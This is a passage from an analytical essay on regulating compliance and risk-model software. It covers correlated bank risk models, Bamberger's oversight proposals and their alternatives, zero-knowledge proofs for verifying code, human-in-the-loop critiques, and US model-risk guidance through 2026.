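A single bank that underestimates its risks may fail without taking others with it. The danger is greater when many firms use similar risk models, because they are likely to buy similar assets and sell them at the same time.

Suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same bonds, and each has an internal limit of $20 million on its one-day VaR. When the standard deviation of daily returns is 0.5 per cent, each bank's VaR is $11.6 million, well within the limit. Bad news then raises the standard deviation to 1 per cent, and each bank's VaR rises to $23.3 million. To get back under the limit, each bank sells about $140 million of bonds, for a total of $1.4 billion.

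Those sales push prices down and unsettle the market further. If the standard deviation reaches 1.5 per cent, the VaR on each bank's remaining $860 million of bonds is about $30 million, so each has to sell roughly another $287 million, twice as much as in the first round. Every bank has followed a sensible rule, but its model treats volatility as external when the banks' own selling is now causing it. Fanto describes a related failure. Models that examined each asset in isolation missed tail dependence, in which a loss in one market sets off losses in others.

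Something similar happened in August 2007 among hedge funds that picked shares by computer. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of the kind they believed many of these funds used. It bought shares that had recently lagged the market and bet against those that had beaten it. The strategy lost 6.85 per cent over three days and then gained 5.92 per cent on the fourth, although the wider market showed little sign of trouble at first. Khandani and Lo inferred that one or more large funds had sold in a hurry, which hurt others with similar holdings and forced them to sell too. They did not have the funds' trading records, but the quick rebound fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

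Contracts between firms can also spread an error. Banks bought protection from the insurer AIG against defaults on mortgage securities, and each buyer could regard its own risk as lower. But much of the risk had moved to AIG, so the buyers were safe only as long as AIG could pay. Borge said that participants in these chains did not necessarily know or care what the others were doing. A risk model that covers only one bank's books will not capture this dependence on other firms, even if every figure in it is correct.

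Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, may make firms' decisions more alike. Allen (2019), in *Driverless Finance*, uses the term "correlation by algorithm" for what could happen if financial firms hand their decisions to a few algorithms. She particularly worries about rare situations for which the training data offer little guidance, because an algorithm's behavior is then hard to predict and sometimes hard to explain afterwards. *Compliance Personnel* warns that firms may fail to anticipate how competing algorithms will interact. It adds that traders and their supervisors already struggle to keep a feel for the market as machines make more of the decisions.

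Regulators were slower to worry. Allen recounts that in 2017 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, concluded that new financial technology posed no compelling risks to stability. By November 2024 the board was warning that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more correlated, which would worsen market stress.

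In its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, the board proposes indicators that authorities could use to detect such a build-up. These cover how far firms depend on outside suppliers, how concentrated those suppliers are and whether markets are becoming more correlated. Sharing a supplier and sharing a model carry different risks. If a cloud company fails, all the banks that rely on it may lose a service at once, whatever assets they hold. A flawed model can lead all the banks using it to buy the same bad asset, even when every system is working. The board found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring either danger and lacked consistent definitions of AI and much of the data they would need.

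## How Bamberger would have regulators oversee compliance software

Bamberger wanted regulators to inspect compliance software and help design it. *Macro- and Micro-Level Effects on Responsive Financial Regulation* (Ford 2011) counts his proposal among the calls for stronger public oversight that followed the crisis, calling it "a more activist regulatory model". Bradley's review in Jotwell lists four parts of the proposal: more transparency, more technical expertise among regulators, continuing collaboration with firms on design, and recognition that human judgment matters.

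### The four reforms

Transparency is meant to expose the hidden legal and statistical choices that programmers make. A bank, for example, would show its supervisor how it calculated its capital ratio from its loan records. It is harder to say how much the bank should show. A written description of the model is easy to hand over, but it records what the bank intended and may omit a programmer's shortcut. The source code leaves out much less, but could take months to read. Georgetown Law's *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024) lists another option, black-box testing, among the technical information that agencies need from firms. The tester feeds invented cases into a system and checks the output. A supervisor could enter the same imaginary borrower twice, once with a missing default record, and see whether the estimated risk falls. Bradley's outline doesn't specify which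 of these methods to use, or whether a vendor that owns the code would have to disclose it.

Bamberger also wanted regulators to have more technical skill, because disclosure is of little use to an agency that can't interpret it. The agency would have to develop that skill, and a legislature would have to fund it. Thirteen years after his article, financial agencies still employed mostly economists, lawyers and accountants, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2023). The same post warns that officials may be too slow to intervene when an automated system fails, and may be unable to review the huge volumes of data used to train a machine-learning program. Agencies would therefore need their own software. That software would also contain somebody's interpretation of the law, so an agency that builds it would face a version of the problem it is trying to police.

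Collaboration addresses the concern that a broad principle becomes a narrow rule with no official present. Bamberger (2006) had already written about "agencies as educators", and an agency has the advantage of seeing many firms. Suppose ten companies run a check like the one that compares new suppliers with ninety days of payment approvals, and three find frauds that took 120 days to surface. The agency can warn the other seven, which could not have learned this from their own records.

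Legal scholars call this general approach "new governance". It favours flexible goals and joint problem-solving over detailed commands. In *New Governance in the Teeth of Human Frailty*, Ford (2009) describes the regulator's job as gathering what firms learn from their separate experiments and pushing the laggards to improve.

Such an arrangement leaves unsettled whether an agency can still punish a firm when a system the agency helped design goes wrong. If it can't, firms can treat its advice as permission, and if it can, they have a reason to keep quiet in design meetings. It is also unsettled who else takes part in the design. A bank and its supervisor can agree on a model without hearing from any borrowers or depositors. That would give the regulator the knowledge it lacks, but it falls well short of the public notice and comment required of agencies by administrative law, from which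 Bamberger draws his own tests.

The emphasis on human judgment is meant to counter automation bias, and firms would do most of the work. One way to do it is to have the software show the uncertainty in its results. In the earlier bond example, the choice of how many days of prices to use could more than triple a bank's value at risk. A screen could show the result of each choice and require the manager to record which one she relied on and why. This takes a few minutes and gives an examiner a record to review. Someone would still have to decide which decisions must wait for a person, and how much evidence that person needs before overruling the system.

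### Who else could carry the burden

Bamberger's plan puts a heavy load on public agencies. Other scholars would move some of it elsewhere.

Erik Gerding, whose diagnosis of the crisis resembled Bamberger's, wanted regulators to promote open-source software for the models used to market financial products. As Ford notes, this would bring public input as well as transparency. Outside experts would do much of the checking at little cost to the agency, and they might have challenged a flawed assumption about house prices sooner. But publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will read it. If many people used the same respected free model, they could also all make the same mistake and then sell the same assets at the same time.

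Susan Morse considered enforcing the law against the makers of compliance software instead of each customer, though only as a thought experiment that she did not endorse. In her example of unpaid breaks, the vendor could be liable for the whole $10 billion a year in lost wages, so it would have a strong reason not to leave that setting to a junior programmer. But it can be hard to tell whether the vendor or the customer made the mistake, and Tippett and colleagues could not tell for the timecard menu they examined. A vendor that fears such liability may also leave the market or sell only software that applies the most cautious reading of every rule.

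Packin proposed a "technology judgement rule". The name recalls the business judgment rule in American company law, under which courts generally decline to second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith. A rule built on that pattern would place the burden on boards, because directors would have a defence for a system's failure only if they had questioned the system before relying on it. Boards are well placed to demand answers from vendors, but they could easily manufacture a record of diligent questions, and a court would learn little about the code from the minutes. Packin also wanted firms to consult regulators before taking on outside technology partners.

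The firm's own compliance staff are closest to the software. In *Compliance Personnel*, the law professor Onnig Dombalagian describes them as the "architects and engineers" of automated compliance systems. They know both the rules and the business, and they can notice an odd result the same day. But they work for the firm, which sets their budget, and a small brokerage with two compliance officers is unlikely to redesign its software. Dombalagian points out that firms without the resources of their larger rivals depend on the systems they can afford, and that some may simplify the services they offer customers because adapting the software costs too much.

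These proposals suit different kinds of rule. Vendor liability makes most sense where the law is settled and thousands of employers use the same code, as with paid breaks. It would work badly for a bank's estimate of default risk, because a wrong forecast is not necessarily a fault and nobody outside the bank may know about the estimate for years. If a skilled supervisor exists, Bamberger's choice of relying on one still looks best for such estimates.

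### Too few officials, too close to the firms

Before the financial crisis, regulators often lacked the staff for this kind of oversight. Ford reports that the SEC division overseeing the five investment banks in its capital programme had seven staff and no executive director, and completed no inspections of those firms in the eighteen months before Bear Stearns collapsed. In Britain, a division of the Financial Services Authority whose work included Basel II lost about twenty staff between 2004 and 2008. Ford argues that letting firms choose their own methods requires at least as much supervision as detailed rules do, because officials must test each firm's reasoning, even though the approach had looked like a way to save public money.

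More staff would not necessarily stop regulators from drifting towards the industry's point of view. In 2008, Ford and David Hess studied a small-scale version of this problem at companies that had settled charges by agreeing to hire an independent monitor. The monitor was very often a former prosecutor with little or no experience of the work. Some monitors examined the company's culture, while others with almost identical instructions thought culture was outside their job. Monitors could come to regard the company as their client, and prosecutors were keen to close the file. The monitors' reports stayed confidential, so later monitors learned nothing from them. These problems could arise without corruption because everyone involved wanted the matter to end smoothly.

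That is awkward for a reform that relies on officials and firms working together. Ford would keep the collaborative approach but protect the most important safeguards with blunt rules until regulators can manage something better. She cites Canada, which capped its banks' assets at a comparatively low multiple of their capital and came through the crisis well. She is careful with this example because researchers at the International Monetary Fund thought the banks' insured retail deposits mattered more.

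Banking supervisors later moved in the same direction. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that the risk total a bank calculates with its own models could not fall below 72.5 per cent of the total under standard formulas. If the formulas imply $8 billion of capital and the bank's models imply $4 billion, the bank must hold $5.8 billion. The floor limits the damage when a supervisor misses a bad model, but it also loses some of the sensitivity to risk that justified using models. It can't be applied where there is no standard formula, as with most accounting controls.

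### Checking software without revealing it

Firms object that disclosure would reveal their trade secrets to competitors and help people cheat. The concern about cheating has some merit, since a clerk who knows that the supplier check covers the past ninety days can wait until day ninety-one. Confidential disclosure to a regulator largely avoids both problems, and bank examiners already handle secret information. But workers, borrowers and independent experts then have to trust the regulator's assessment.

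Bamberger returned to the problem in 2022 with Ran Canetti, Shafi Goldwasser, Rebecca Wexler and Evan Zimmerman, in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser helped invent the idea in the 1980s.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to a colour-blind man. His friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he brings them out, she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he is almost certain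 that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

A firm can use mathematics to prove facts about its software. It first publishes a "commitment", a kind of digital fingerprint that ties the firm to one version of its program and data without disclosing either. It then produces a proof that this program, run on this data, gave a particular result, or that the result has some property. Anyone with the right software can check the proof.

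A labour inspector could demand a proof from the retailer whose program rounded clock times to the nearest quarter-hour. The proof would have to show that no worker's rounded hours for the year came to less than the hours actually clocked. An honest retailer could supply such a proof without showing its code or anyone's timecards, but this retailer could not, because the claim about hours would be false. Similarly, a company could prove that it had run its supplier check on every payment while keeping the ninety days secret.

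Zero-knowledge proofs can establish only claims that someone has written as exact statements. In this example, the inspector had to choose a year as the period over which rounding must balance. A bank could prove that its capital ratio came from the model its supervisor approved, but not that the model's assumptions about the housing market were sensible. The proofs also don't establish that the data were true when the firm committed to them, and for large programs they can take far more computing than the original calculation. They therefore answer the secrecy objection fairly well for settled rules, but much less well for the open-ended judgments that worried Bamberger most.

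### When a person is not enough

The easiest way to comply with a demand for human judgment is to add a signature. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain why this often fails. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker notices a weakness in the machine, adds a person who is supposed to make up for it, and assumes that the two together will have the strengths of both. But the combination has problems of its own, as it did for the students in the simulated flying task.

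A heavy workload makes the problem worse. A manager who receives 400 alerts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She will approve nearly all of them, and if one turns out to be a fraud, the log will list her as the person who approved it.

Crootof and her colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system, starting with what the person is there to do. Someone meant to catch errors needs time, independent evidence and the power to stop the process, while someone meant to take responsibility needs real authority over the outcome, or she is only a convenient person to blame. This is a strong objection to merely requiring a signature. It is a weaker objection to Bamberger's proposal, which covered the design of the whole risk system, and the work of Skitka and her colleagues on accountability suggests that design can help.

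### What American bank supervisors did

In April 2011, about a year after the article appeared, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known to bankers as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people other than the developers test them, and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. The guidance has much in common with what Bamberger wanted, though the supervisors had lived through the same financial crisis and already knew that models fail.

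On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge and acknowledges that building a model is "not purely a technical exercise" because the developer's judgment affects its assumptions and design. It also says that sound practice for a vendor's model, whose code the bank may never see, still includes understanding the model's design, having someone validate it and monitoring its results.

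The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, but they can still act against a bank whose poor handling of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. They also ask banks to consider how several models might fail together because they share data or assumptions. This advice covers the models within one bank, but in the earlier example of forced bond sales, the danger came from ten banks using similar models.

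Much compliance software falls outside the guidance. The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and they exclude software that follows fixed rules. The guidance therefore covers a bank's estimate of default risk but not the ninety-day supplier check. Systems for detecting money laundering can be of either kind. A program that estimates statistically how suspicious a payment looks is likely to count as a model, but one that flags any account with ten cash deposits in a week would not. The new guidance also replaced a separate statement on these systems that supervisors had issued in 2021.

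This boundary makes sense for preventing bad forecasts, but it helps less with misreadings of the law, which usually take the form of fixed rules. Bank supervisors applied something close to Bamberger's remedy to the risk models discussed in the previous section, but left legal interpretations in code to ordinary compliance examinations.

The 2026 guidance covers older kinds of machine learning but not generative AI, such as chatbots, or agentic AI, which can act on its own. The agencies considered both too new and fast-changing to include, and told banks to rely on their general risk controls. By July they were planning a joint request for information about these technologies, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

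The OCC moved first, giving its examiners a framework in early November for reviewing banks' use of generative and agentic systems. It calls these systems "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order issued the previous month. Newsroom America reported that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. The framework (OCC, 2026) has sixteen components, including compliance, vendors, testing and human oversight. Its main principle is that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic rule-following agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos. For software that applies the law, this is a better test than the one in the April guidance because it depends on the consequences of failure, not on whether the software uses statistics. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says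 that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

### From firms to government purchasing

Many of these arguments now belong to a field called algorithmic accountability, whose members want people who build or use automated decision systems to explain them and answer for their effects. Bamberger wrote early about several of the field's main concerns, including secret code, private companies making public decisions, and staff who trust the output too much. He can't be credited with founding the field, because Citron had raised similar concerns about government systems two years before him. Judging by citations, he more specifically influenced scholars of financial regulation and compliance. Ford discussed Bamberger's proposal alongside Gerding's in 2011, Packin built on his account of programmers in 2018, and the online casebook *Compliance and Computation* includes *Technologies of Compliance*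 among its readings.

His reforms also left out people whom later writers focused on, such as rejected borrowers and underpaid workers. The measures Bradley describes operate between regulators and firms, and none of them gives these people a right to an explanation. Programs that learn their own rules from data also did not fit easily into Bamberger's account, in which programmers translate the law.

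In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Bamberger examined how governments buy machine-learning software. Suppose a county buys a program that predicts which defendants will commit another crime if released before trial. Someone has to choose the score that counts as "high risk". Lowering that score keeps more harmless people in jail but releases fewer people who will offend again. Choosing it is therefore a policy decision, but if the county treats the program as an ordinary purchase, the vendor makes that decision and the public hears only about the price and delivery date.

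Mulligan and Bamberger argued that agencies should make such choices through the procedures they use for other policies, with expert advice, public participation and recorded reasons. An agency that adopts a system without reasoned deliberation about the values built into it risks acting in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. They also called for "contestable design", in which the software exposes settings that involve value judgments and lets people revise them during use. In the county's case, judges and the public would see the threshold, and officials could change it when the results came in.

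The argument has a stronger legal basis than the one Bamberger made in 2010, because administrative law can apply directly when the buyer is an agency, without an analogy between companies and agencies. A bank that buys its software from the same vendor still does not owe the public such an explanation.
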